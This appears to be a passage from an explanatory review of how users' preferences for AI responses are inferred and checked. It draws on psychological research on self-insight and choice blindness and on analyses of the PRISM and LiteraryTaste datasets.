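Each branch of a tree checks votes one at a time until it ends in a choice. Suppose there are 29 principles and each votes for A or B. A branch can't safely end in "A" until it has checked 15 votes for A, because with only 14 the remaining votes might all go to B. That leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so the ending covers at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, of the possible combinations of votes. A wins in half of all 2²⁹ combinations, or 2²⁸, so the tree needs at least 2²⁸ / 2¹⁴ = 16,384 endings for A alone. For any odd number d of principles, the minimum is 2^((d − 1)/2),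 which doubles with every two principles added.

Priority vote is easier. The tree checks the top principle, ends if that principle favours A or B, and moves to the next if it doesn't apply. This takes two endings per principle plus one for when none applies, so a constitution of 30 principles needs 61.

Researchers keep trees small so that people can read them and so that they don't fit chance patterns in the training data. A small tree can't tally many principles, so it tends to rank a few. With ICAI+ principles, the fitted trees made the same choice as priority vote on 95.5% of new pairs and as majority vote on 83.7%. The 30 principles had been selected to suit majority vote, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees. A small tree may make Maria appear to have two or three strict priorities even if she weighs many small considerations against one another.

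### Agreeing with a principle and agreeing with its use

Clifford and colleagues tested no users, so we can only infer what their results mean for user confirmation. Maria can agree that a principle is hers without agreeing with the choices a model makes when applying it. In the tablecloth example, she could sincerely endorse all three principles and still be annoyed to receive the two polite sentences. When two models choose different responses based on the same principle, at most one of them can be applying it as she meant it.

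The closest evidence from people comes from Pan and colleagues, who used the MultiPref raters' own scores. Each rater compared two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also made an overall choice. The researchers predicted that choice with their strict rule, which picks a response only if it is better on some criterion and worse on none. The prediction was wrong in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%) when they used the rater's own scores, and in 780 (28.8%) when they used the average of the other three raters' scores. Using a single other rater's scores gave a similar increase.

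Only the people applying the criteria changed, not the criteria or the rule. The 0.6% probably exaggerates how well the raters' own scores explain their choices, since someone who has already decided which response is better may adjust the scores to match. The 28.8% doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that even if every rater had agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness were what mattered, having somebody else apply those criteria would often have led to a different choice from the rater's.

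A model standing in for the user may take her principles particularly literally. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judging models came closest to human raters when a criterion pointed to something visible in the text. They did worse when its meaning seemed to depend on what the raters knew from elsewhere, such as how an essay compares with others by language learners. Literal reading may explain this, but the data can't separate it from the models' shared training or their reluctance to give top marks. The study of detailed definitions found that models followed the written text more faithfully than human annotators did, because people fell back on intuition. That helps a company enforce a policy, but it could also mean that a model follows Maria's principle to the letter in cases where she would have made an exception without thinking about it.

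*Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends supplementing general principles with human decisions about concrete cases, much as courts rely on precedents. Concrete cases would also provide a stricter test of whether users confirm their inferred principles. Besides showing Maria the wording of the principles, researchers could show her pairs of responses for which majority vote and priority vote select different responses, or for which two annotator models apply a principle differently, and ask which response she would want. Her answers would apply only to the model and executor tested, so a company that later replaced either would have to check again.

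## Experiments on whether people know their own criteria

If Maria confirms that she favours polite answers, she is making a claim about how she judges. Psychologists were testing such claims decades before anyone collected judgements of AI responses. They ask people what matters in their judgements and compare the answers with estimates made from the judgements themselves. They call the closeness of the match self-insight.

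### Estimating a person's criteria

Most of this work uses the lens model, which Egon Brunswik devised to describe perception and Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgement in 1955. The model describes how people judge things they can't observe directly, as they often have to. A doctor can't see a disease directly, for example, so she relies on cues such as symptoms and test results, each of which is only partly reliable. In the standard diagram, lines spread out from the disease to the cues and then converge on the doctor's judgement, like light passing through a lens. The lines from the disease represent how well each cue predicts it, and the lines to the judgement represent how much the doctor relies on each cue.

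Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) combined decades of lens-model studies in a meta-analysis, mainly to find out how accurate people's judgements are. Measuring accuracy requires knowing how the cues relate to both the truth, such as a patient's disease, and the person's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis. A preference for one answer over another can't be checked against a truth of this kind, so only the relationship between cues and judgement is relevant here. Researchers study it through policy capturing. They show a person many cases, record the judgements and fit a regression that estimates how much weight the person gives each cue. These weights are the person's policy. Researchers also ask the person to report weights, often by dividing 100 points among the cues.

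Suppose that Maria scores eight answers from 1 to 10. The answers cover every combination of length, tone and whether there is an example.

| Answer | Without an example | With an example |
|---|---|---|
| Short, curt | 3 | 4 |
| Short, polite | 5 | 4 |
| Long, curt | 6 | 7 |
| Long, polite | 8 | 9 |

Long answers average 7.5 and short ones 4, a difference of 3.5. The difference is 1.5 for politeness and 0.5 for examples. Because the eight answers are perfectly balanced, a regression gives exactly these numbers:

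score = 3 + 3.5 × long + 1.5 × polite + 0.5 × example

Each cue counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't, so length accounts for 3.5 of the 5.5 points that the cues can add, or 64%. Maria then divides 100 points among the cues according to how much she thinks each one affected her scores.

| Cue | Estimated weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 64 | 30 |
| Politeness | 27 | 30 |
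| Example | 9 | 40 |

Maria's report overstates the effect of examples and understates that of length. Researchers usually summarise such a comparison as a correlation, which here is −0.75. Correlations can make self-insight look better than it is. If Maria had reported 40, 30 and 30, the correlation would be 0.95, although she would still have greatly understated the effect of length.

The estimated weights apply only to answers like these eight. If the long answers had been only a little longer than the short ones, length would probably have affected Maria's scores less. She may have been thinking of AI answers in general when she divided the points, in which case both sets of weights could be right.

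The regression Movva and his co-authors used on preference data works in much the same way, except that it describes many people together and takes one feature at a time. Studies of individuals typically need dozens of judgements per person, because people are less consistent than Maria.

### Why reported and estimated weights differ

Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found "serious discrepancies" between reported and estimated weights. People tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate that of major ones, as Maria did. A year later, Slovic and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.34 between the two sets of weights for 13 stockbrokers who judged stocks using eight cues. Each cue was the most important according to at least one broker.

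People also report using more cues than the regressions detect. When Summers and colleagues (1970) had students assess countries using four cues, 98% said they had used all four, but the regressions detected all four for only 26%. A regression can miss a cue with a small weight, though, so some of the students may have been right.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that such results understate how much people know about themselves. Researchers estimate the weights from every judgement, but people usually report their weights only once, after judging what may be hundreds of cases, when they may have forgotten a good deal. People may also answer a different question from the one the researchers meant, such as how important a symptom is for diagnosing the disease rather than how much it affected their own diagnoses.

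To reduce forgetting, Lagnado and colleagues (2006) asked people after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue. The reported and estimated weights then correlated strongly. But the participants were learning a new task in the laboratory, and people may find it easier to report a rule they are just working out than their long-standing tastes in writing.

Another explanation is that experimenters often vary cues independently, so that they can estimate the influence of each, even when the cues are correlated in real life. Newell and Shanks describe a doctor who judges hypertension by looking at either a patient's weight or their blood pressure, because the two usually go together. When they vary independently, the doctor may keep switching between them and later rate both as very important, while the regression finds only a moderate influence for each. Reilly and Doherty (1992),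 in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, did find closer matches when the cues were correlated as they are in real life. But strong correlations bring back the problem with Maria's first four pairs, where no regression could separate length from politeness.

People may also not add up weighted cues. Someone who uses strict priorities, like the priority vote in the tablecloth example, can't express those priorities by dividing 100 points. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a self-insight study estimates two models, one from the judgements and one from the person's description. A mismatch between them can come from a flaw in either. When Ikomi and Guion (2000) let flight instructors describe their policies in structured interviews, the descriptions predicted the judgements of 12 of the 19 instructors better than the regression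 weights did.

These objections don't explain every mismatch. In her doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) studied how family doctors decide on treatment and found that they overrated certain cues. She tested whether the doctors knew their policies but couldn't state them, and whether the pattern was an artefact of using a linear model. She rejected both explanations.

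Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, recorded which information 30 family doctors chose to look at while deciding on prescriptions. When the doctors rated how much each piece of information had influenced them, their ratings resembled what they had looked at more than what had affected their decisions. They may therefore have known what they paid attention to but not how much difference it made. Similarly, if Maria says that accuracy matters most to her, she may be describing how carefully she checks for mistakes, even if she rarely finds any.

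### Recognising one's own policy

In all these studies, people had to describe their own criteria. A person who confirms an inferred preference has an easier task, because somebody else has already written the description. Reilly and Doherty tested something close to this in two studies. In 1989, 40 students assessed jobs using 19 cues, and in 1992, 77 students assessed possible room-mates using six or 12 cues. The researchers turned the weights each student gave the cues into a profile, then asked students to find their own profile among those of other participants.

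The students' reported weights were no better than usual. In the 1989 study, their average correlation with the estimated weights was 0.20 when students reported them before the task and 0.44 when they reported them afterwards. Yet the students identified their own policies, both estimated and reported, far more often than chance would predict, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight".

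Some students could easily recognise their reported policy because they remembered particular numbers, such as having given 2.5 points to one attribute. They couldn't have recognised their estimated policy this way, because they had never seen its weights.

The researchers also used both sets of weights to predict judgements they had held back. The estimated weights predicted these better for almost every student. So people could often recognise a description of their criteria that predicted their judgements better than their own description did. This is probably the most encouraging result in the older literature for anyone who wants users to confirm inferred preferences.

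Newell and Shanks describe how Harries and colleagues repeated the test with 32 family doctors. Each doctor had decided on treatment for 130 hypothetical patients, using 13 cues such as age and cholesterol level, and had then rated the importance of each cue. Ten months later, the doctors saw two sets of 12 bar charts, one showing estimated policies and the other showing reported ones. Each set contained the doctor's own chart and 11 from randomly chosen colleagues. From each set, the doctors chose the three charts that seemed closest to their own policy and ranked them.

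| Type of policy | Own chart among the three chosen | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the decisions | 48% | 25% |
| Reported by the doctor | 50% | 25% |

The result for estimated policies is what we would expect if about three in ten doctors recognised their own chart and the others guessed. The doctors' choices were much more accurate than chance but far from reliable. Some charts were probably so alike that even a doctor with perfect self-insight could have picked the wrong one.

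The doctors were hardly any better at picking out their own earlier ratings. A doctor who failed to pick out the estimated policy therefore did not necessarily think it was wrong. If Maria rejects an inferred preference, it would help to know how often she also rejects preferences she stated herself some months earlier.

The doctors also couldn't get a better score by being agreeable, because they had to choose between their own policy and other people's. Researchers could test inferred preferences in the same way, by mixing Maria's constitution with those of 11 other users. However, a doctor could pick the closest chart without thinking it was accurate. The studies also used cues, such as a patient's age, that the experimenters had chosen in advance and everyone understood. Methods like inverse constitutional AI have to discover the cues as well, and may describe them in ways that a user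 wouldn't.

### Explaining a single choice

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In their best-known demonstration, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choices by qualities such as how well made the stockings were. Nobody mentioned position, and people asked about it directly tended to deny that it had affected them.

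Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what usually causes it, and that an outside observer can do this just as well. If participants' explanations are no more accurate than observers' explanations, there is no need to assume that participants have any special knowledge of themselves.

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the experimenters in the stockings study had asked about the wrong cause. Newell and Shanks develop this argument by noting that people usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If people compared each pair with the previous one and switched to the new pair unless it seemed worse, they would end up with the last pair, because the stockings were identical. They would be right to say that they had compared quality and right to deny having cared about position, which only determined the order of the comparisons.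 Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

According to the reply, people could have described their rule correctly, but they were still mistaken about the stockings if they believed the chosen pair was better made. The difference between knowing a rule and applying it correctly also matters for judgements of AI responses. Length may affect Maria's choices only because long answers seem more thorough to her. She could then truthfully say that she prefers thorough answers, and an analyst would also be right that length predicts her choices. If the long answers are no more thorough than the short ones, she knows her criterion but misapplies it. Asking her whether she prefers long answers wouldn't reveal this mistake, so the researchers would have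 to check whether the answers she considered thorough really were.

Later studies also contradicted the claim about observers. Newell and Shanks cite three from the 1980s in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers did. They regard the original claim as far too strong, but they are more sceptical about unconscious influences than many psychologists.

Comparison with observers is still a useful standard. In the experiment by Vodrahalli and co-authors, strangers found GPT-4o's reasons for a choice plausible about 70% of the time. If raters accepted reasons for their own choices equally often, their acceptance would be weak evidence that the reasons were true. It would be stronger evidence if raters rejected some of the plausible reasons and the ones they accepted predicted their later choices better.

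### Swapping the chosen response

To test people's explanations more directly, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose between two faces and then explain the choice, but on some trials secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Researchers call this choice blindness. People did better in later experiments on their own moral attitudes, detecting between a third and a half of the changes.

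Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After ten of the comparisons, participants saw a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four of those pages showed the response the participant had rejected. The pages didn't show the other response or whether the displayed one had been A or B.

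Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant compared explanations of why Lucifer is known as the morning star and chose an answer about the planet Venus. After the swap, they saw an answer stating that Lucifer is itself a planet, and they praised it for its specific and accurate information. The reasons people gave after undetected swaps were about as long as their other reasons and took about as much time to write. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the stated reason led to the choice.

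Some justifications still matched the response the participant had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen. Wu interprets this as implicit memory. These people may instead have already had a reason in mind and typed it without reading the page closely. In that case, they failed to notice the swap but may have reported their real reason. Other justifications were so vague that they would have suited either response, as would a statement like "you value clear and helpful answers".

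The 91% figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed response wasn't the one they had selected, so criticising the response didn't count. The 18 detections came from 11 people, but nine others who hadn't objected to any swap described the swaps in a questionnaire after the task. They may have noticed during the task and kept quiet, perhaps assuming a technical fault, or they may have become suspicious only when they saw the questions.

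The coding is also uncertain. Two language models decided which justifications counted as detections, and they agreed on every case. Deciding which response a justification described was harder. Language models did most of this coding too, and a second review moved 13 justifications out of the group coded as describing the swapped response. The stated range for undetected swaps, 86% to 94%, was calculated as if the 200 trials were independent, but each participant contributed four, so the true uncertainty is larger.

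Some of the pairs may have been hard to tell apart, because the selection rule required only that the two texts differ by slightly more than a tenth, measured by the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Participants also had no personal stake in the conversations. Someone who had asked the question and needed the answer might remember much better which response they had chosen.

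Wu argues that these results cast doubt on the labels used to train AI models. But a normal annotation platform would have recorded each choice before the swap, so 91% isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The experiment is much more relevant to written reasons and to any study that asks people to confirm an account of what they did.

Confirming a preference may also change it. Wu cites experiments in which people who had defended a swapped face were more likely to choose it later, and others in which reversing people's answers on political issues shifted their voting intentions. If researchers tell Maria that she prefers concise answers, she might begin to choose them. Her later choices would then seem to support an inference that was wrong when the researchers made it. They could guard against this by collecting the test choices before showing her the inference.

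### Judging the same pair twice

The swap experiments don't show whether people would make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model had written one answer in each pair using stored information about the participant and the other without it. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

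| Original judgement | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. It is close to the 66% agreement between different people in AlpacaFarm, although the questions and scale were different. The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible but could be due to chance in a sample this small. Participants could answer "about the same", so some changes were probably from a preference to a tie, which is less serious than a reversal.

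Inconsistency limits how well any method can predict choices. Suppose that there are no ties, and that for every pair Maria picks one response with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, independently each time. She makes the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 68% when p is 0.8. Even someone who knew her preferences perfectly could then predict only 80% of her choices, by always naming the response she picks more often.

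The limit is lower if she is certain about some pairs and indifferent about others. For example, she might always choose the same response in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the rest. She would again repeat 68% of her choices, but the best possible predictions would be right only 68% of the time. So under these assumptions, a repeat rate of 68% puts the limit between 68% and 80%.

The reward model in the same study, which used features that a language model had proposed after reading some of the judgements, correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences from people whose judgements it hadn't been trained on. By the same calculation, a repeat rate of 73.9% for strong preferences puts the limit on accuracy somewhere between 74% and 85%. The model's accuracy may therefore be much closer to the best possible than it appears, though the limit is very rough because it is based on only 46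 repeated judgements. The limits for Arena or PRISM could be quite different.

Inconsistency also makes self-insight look worse than it is. If someone's judgements vary at random, so do the weights that a regression estimates from them, and reported weights vary too. The standard formula for this effect is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of weights, meaning how well each would correlate with a second measurement of the same thing. If the estimated weights had a reliability of 0.8 and the reported weights 0.5, even perfect self-insight would produce a correlation of only 0.63. Low correlations like the stockbrokers' 0.34 therefore can't be taken at face value, especially when people reported their weights only once.

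A reason for a single choice is harder still to interpret. Maria may explain on Monday that she picked an answer for its detail, then see the same pair on Thursday and pick the other answer because it is easier to read. Both reasons could be sincere and describe things she cares about. But a principle drawn from the first choice alone would make her preference for detail look much firmer than it is. Asking her about the same pair twice would reveal the inconsistency, but it requires an extra judgement.

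Users may not realise that their preferences have changed. *Positive Illusions* (2005) reports two studies, each a year long, that repeatedly asked graduating students about their preferences during their search for a full-time job. The students believed their preferences had been more consistent than their earlier answers showed.

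## Surveys of stated priorities compared with ratings

Studies of self-insight have often involved a few dozen people judging cases that the experimenters designed. PRISM, the dataset from which Findeis and colleagues drew their two regional groups, allows a similar comparison for well over a thousand people judging answers to their own questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked them what mattered in an AI response before showing them any.

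The survey took place in late 2023. Participants used a slider to show how strongly they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The slider recorded a number from 0 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Seven of the attributes in these statements came up again later: factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and how well the response reflects the participant's own values.

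Each participant then held up to six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and her co-authors had told the models to use at most 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. After each conversation, participants rated their highest-scored answer on the seven attributes, and rated how important each attribute had been in choosing it. PRISM therefore contains each participant's stated preferences, judgements and reasons for particular judgements.

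Kirk and colleagues found that participants' reasons correlated strongly with their ratings of how well the answer had done, except on safety. Both the reasons and the ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had said in the survey. The researchers suggest that the conversation topics, the models or the task design may have obscured a closer match.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (October 2026), has the most detailed analysis of this mismatch. The table shows its averages for the whole sample.

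| Attribute | Importance in the survey | Importance as a reason for a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

As a group, participants were fairly consistent. The same three attributes rank highest in both columns, and only values changed position much. Participants marked values as not applicable in 21% of the conversations where they could discuss anything, so the average for values leaves out many conversations in which values played no part.

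The weak correlations concern individuals. Knowing that someone scores creativity higher than most people do barely helps predict whether they will later choose an answer for its creativity. This is partly because most people score helpfulness, factuality and fluency near the top of the scale, and it is hard to find a correlation when people's scores barely differ.

### Comparing answers to the same question

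Chen and colleagues used only the responses to opening messages, because that is where several models answer the same text. This left 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 participants, who had a median of six conversations each. The researchers compared each response only with the others in its conversation.

For example, suppose Maria scores four answers to one question 80, 70, 50 and 40, and their lengths are 70, 60, 50 and 40 words. Her average score is 60 and the average length is 55 words. The scores differ from their average by +20, +10, −10 and −20, and the lengths by +15, +5, −5 and −15. The best-fitting line through these differences rises by 1.4 points per word. If Maria rated more generously and gave every answer ten extra points, or if an easy question improved all four answers equally, the differences would stay the same, and so would the result.

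The researchers applied this idea to twelve features of the text at once, adjusting for each model's average quality and each answer's position on the screen. They designed seven of the features to represent the seven attributes in the survey. The other five, such as length, have no counterpart there. The table shows, for ten of the twelve features, how much the rating changes when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same.

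| Feature of the response | Attribute it stands for | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 |
| No truncation, repetition or invented dialogue | fluency | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | values | +0.83 |
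| Phrases that introduce viewpoints | diversity of viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Phrases that urge caution | safety | +0.05 |
| Variety of vocabulary | creativity | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | factuality | −0.51 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, even though the models had instructions to keep every answer short. This wasn't only because better models write more, since length still added 1.84 points in later turns, when participants compared two answers from the same model.

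Chen and colleagues picked these features themselves, whereas inverse constitutional AI and the method of Movva and his co-authors discover them. The analysis therefore doesn't test whether preferences inferred by those methods match what people say. It does show what can go wrong when comparing inferred preferences with stated ones, especially if an attribute is measured poorly.

Several of these measures are poor. The factuality feature counts numbers and capitalised words, so an answer full of wrong dates would score well. The researchers compared each feature with participants' ratings of the answer they had chosen. The factuality feature had almost no association with how factual and informative people found that answer (0.01 on a standardised scale). Length had a stronger but still weak association (0.09). Participants who say that factuality matters may therefore reward long answers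 because these seem more informative.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

Before estimating any of these results, Chen and colleagues planned a test of whether people who care more about an attribute also reward it more. They let the weight of each feature vary from person to person:

weight for a participant = β + γ × (relative importance of the attribute)

Relative importance is the participant's survey score for the attribute minus their average score across all seven attributes, divided by the standard deviation of those seven scores. This prevents people who rate everything highly from seeming to have seven top priorities. It also excludes 33 participants who gave all seven attributes the same score and so had no priorities to test.

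If stated priorities match ratings, γ should be positive. For helpfulness it was 0.69, which means that someone who ranks helpfulness one standard deviation higher than average would put a weight of about 4.4 points on similarity to the prompt, compared with the average of about 3.7. This estimate isn't statistically significant after correcting for the seven attributes tested. Averaged over all seven, γ was 0.09 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25), which suggests that people's stated priorities had almost no bearing on their ratings.

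The researchers then measured the same attributes in two other ways. The first is a composite of all twelve features of a response, weighted by how well they predict participants' perceptions of the attribute. The second is the average score for the attribute that other participants gave to answers from the model that wrote the response, regardless of the response's text. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers built both measures using data from half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

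| Measure of "factual and informative" | Average γ over the seven attributes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy: numbers and capitalised words | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| Composite: all twelve features, fitted to perceptions | 0.33 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Other participants' view of the model | 0.85 | 0.15 to 1.13 |

These estimates come from a single regression with all three measures. The intervals come from a separate check, in which the researchers resampled participants and rebuilt the measures each time. Stated priorities matched ratings when the measure was other people's view of the model, but not when it was the text proxy. The difference between the two estimates was 0.85 (interval 0.16 to 1.12), and it was positive in all 50 random splits of the participants. The estimate for the composite falls between these two, but can't be distinguished from either with these data.

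So people who said factuality mattered to them did tend to favour models that strangers found factual, without knowing which model had written which answer. But the effect is small. Assuming all three measures have the same scale, as the comparison requires, raising an attribute by one standard deviation in someone's priorities adds less than one point to their rating of a model that is one standard deviation stronger on it. In a typical conversation, the ratings of the best and worst answers were 52 points apart.

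The match also varied between attributes. It was clearest for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43), and there was no detectable match for creativity (0.31) or values (0.17). The result for values is unsurprising, because other people's opinions can indicate whether a model writes well but not whether it reflects Maria's values, which may be quite different from theirs.

The planned test found no match. The researchers had also planned to look at other participants' views as a secondary check, but they added the comparison of all three measures later, and they hadn't registered the plan publicly. That comparison is therefore best treated as a promising result that somebody should try to repeat.

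### Requests for shorter or longer answers

The survey had no question about length, so participants couldn't name it as a priority there. After each conversation, however, they wrote a few sentences about what had been good, bad or missing. Chen and colleagues used a set of word rules to search these comments for requests about length. The rules detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

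These requests did correlate with how much length affected people's ratings. The researchers scored each participant by the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones. The weight on length fell by 6.16 points for each unit of this score (standard error 1.54). The average weight is 5.56, and it would be about three points lower for someone who asked for shorter answers in half of her other conversations than for someone who never mentioned length.

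A person might ask for short answers because she had just been giving them high scores, so the researchers repeated the test using only requests from earlier conversations. The coefficient shrank to −3.50, with a standard error of 1.05, but was still clearly different from zero. Adding participants' relative priorities from the survey didn't weaken the association with requests, and the priorities added no detectable information about length.

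Requests written in the same conversation as the ratings had no detectable association with them. This may be because people comment mainly on the answer they chose. For example, someone might pick the longest answer and then complain that it was too long, so their choice would count in favor of length even though they asked for less of it.

The word rules also made many mistakes. An independent reader agreed with about three quarters of the requests the rules flagged, and estimated that the rules missed around four fifths of all requests, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples. Such errors often make an association look weaker than it is, but Chen and colleagues warn that they don't always do so.

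"You ask for shorter answers" is much closer to something observable than "you value helpfulness", and people's statements about answer length carried over to their later ratings. Researchers who want to check an inferred preference about length should ask about length, since a general survey of priorities wouldn't reveal it.

### Four explanations for a weak match

Chen and colleagues consider four reasons why stated priorities might match ratings poorly. More than one can be true, and each has different consequences for anyone who asks users to confirm an inference.

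The older psychology research suggests that the match is weak because people have limited insight into what they reward. If so, it should stay weak however well researchers measure the attributes. The match was above zero when researchers used other people's views of the models, and requests about length were also informative, so people know something about their own criteria. But the effect was less than a point, so their knowledge may still be quite incomplete.

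A stricter test would compare each person's stated priorities with that person's own weights, as the studies of stockbrokers and doctors did. Six conversations per person are far too few to estimate those weights reliably. When the researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.02. By the earlier formula for unreliable measures, even perfectly accurate reports would correlate with weights this noisy at only 0.2 to 0.3. PRISM therefore can't show how much insight any one participant has into their own priorities.

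Mismatched measures are a better-supported explanation. The text proxies mostly failed to capture what participants perceived, so a participant could reward exactly what she said she would and still seem inconsistent. Stated priorities also matched ratings more closely when the measures were based on perceptions. However, the composite weakens this argument because it should have done much better than the proxies if perception were all that mattered. The composite was also a poor measure of perception, with a correlation of 0.01 to 0.12 with the perceptions of held-out participants.

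Aggregation could also produce this pattern. Averaging many other participants' ratings of a model removes much of the noise, and a less noisy measure generally shows a stronger association. The averages for different attributes are also closely correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models, because people tend to rate a good model highly on everything. The match might therefore reflect general quality instead of the attribute the participant named.

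The researchers tested this by pairing each priority with other people's views on a different attribute, such as importance of safety with perceived creativity. The average γ, which was 0.93 when they tested this measure alone, fell to −0.06. When they instead subtracted each model's general quality, the average was 0.29. Participants' priorities therefore seem to be about particular attributes. However, these checks don't address selection, because participants described only the answers they had scored highest, and the averages therefore reflect each model's best-received answers.

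If preferences depend on context, people want different things in different conversations, and no single list of priorities could describe them. There is good evidence for some of this. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations on any topic, and it also counted for more when prompts were long. Refusals lowered ratings less when the topic was controversial. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

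Context doesn't account for all the differences between people, however. The estimated variation in how much participants rewarded length barely changed after the researchers adjusted for conversation type and prompt length. The weight participants gave to length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, roughly one participant in ten would on balance prefer shorter answers. This estimate relies on the statistical model's assumptions, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm it.

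Of the four explanations, mismatched measures seems to deserve the most confidence, though researchers can't yet separate it cleanly from aggregation. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two by varying the attributes and the concrete features of answers independently and asking participants about both in advance.

### Does personal information improve predictions?

Chen and colleagues tested whether knowing more about a participant helps predict which of two answers that participant scored higher in held-out conversations. Their baseline treated all participants alike, using features of the text, the model and the position on the screen, and ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. They then added different kinds of information about the participant.

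| What the researchers added or changed | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about length and formatting | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Which models the participant had liked before | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The participant's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Survey priorities, with others' views of the models | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
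| Personal feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Survey priorities, with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A stronger model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 points, or one more correct pair in about 770. Only the interval for requests lies above zero, and that could easily be luck, since there were twelve comparisons and no correction for multiple comparisons. Replacing the baseline with a more flexible model that still treated everyone alike gained 1.11 points. Some personal information lowered accuracy, probably because the models learned patterns that didn't carry over to new people or conversations.

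Participants do seem to differ from one another, but it is hard to tell from six conversations how any one of them differs. Movva and his co-authors also gained very little when they adjusted one preference for each rater, using up to 16 conversations. Personal weights and survey priorities each slightly reduced the error in predicted ratings, but neither detectably changed the predicted order of the answers.

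These results come from 2023 models that wrote very short answers for paid participants. Longer answers would leave more room for people's tastes to affect their ratings, and regular users have far more than six conversations with an assistant. So 0.13 is not an upper limit on what personal information could achieve in other settings.

### Sixty readers

Personal information should be more useful when each person makes more judgements and tastes in the subject differ widely. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers to make 100 choices each between two passages of fiction or poetry. The passages were about 150 words long, and some were written by language models. Before seeing any passages, the readers completed a survey about how much and why they read, which genres they like, and how important they find twelve qualities, such as an original style or a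 surprising plot.

Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. For each reader, Chung and colleagues trained a small language model on 90 of the reader's choices and tested it on the other ten. On average, these personal models predicted 75.8% of choices, while a collective model predicted 67.7% of majority choices. They conclude that personal taste is easier to model than collective taste, and that survey answers are of limited use for predicting personal taste.

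The first figure is probably too high. The researchers tested each personal model after every one of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. With only ten pairs in the test, a model that guessed at random in every round would average about 74% by this method. Real training gives similar results from one round to the next, so the inflation must be smaller than that suggests, but we can't tell how large it is. The collective model was tested on 200 pairs each time, so luck affects its result much less. A simpler personal model, a logistic regression that didn't involve choosing the best round, was right about 62% of the time.

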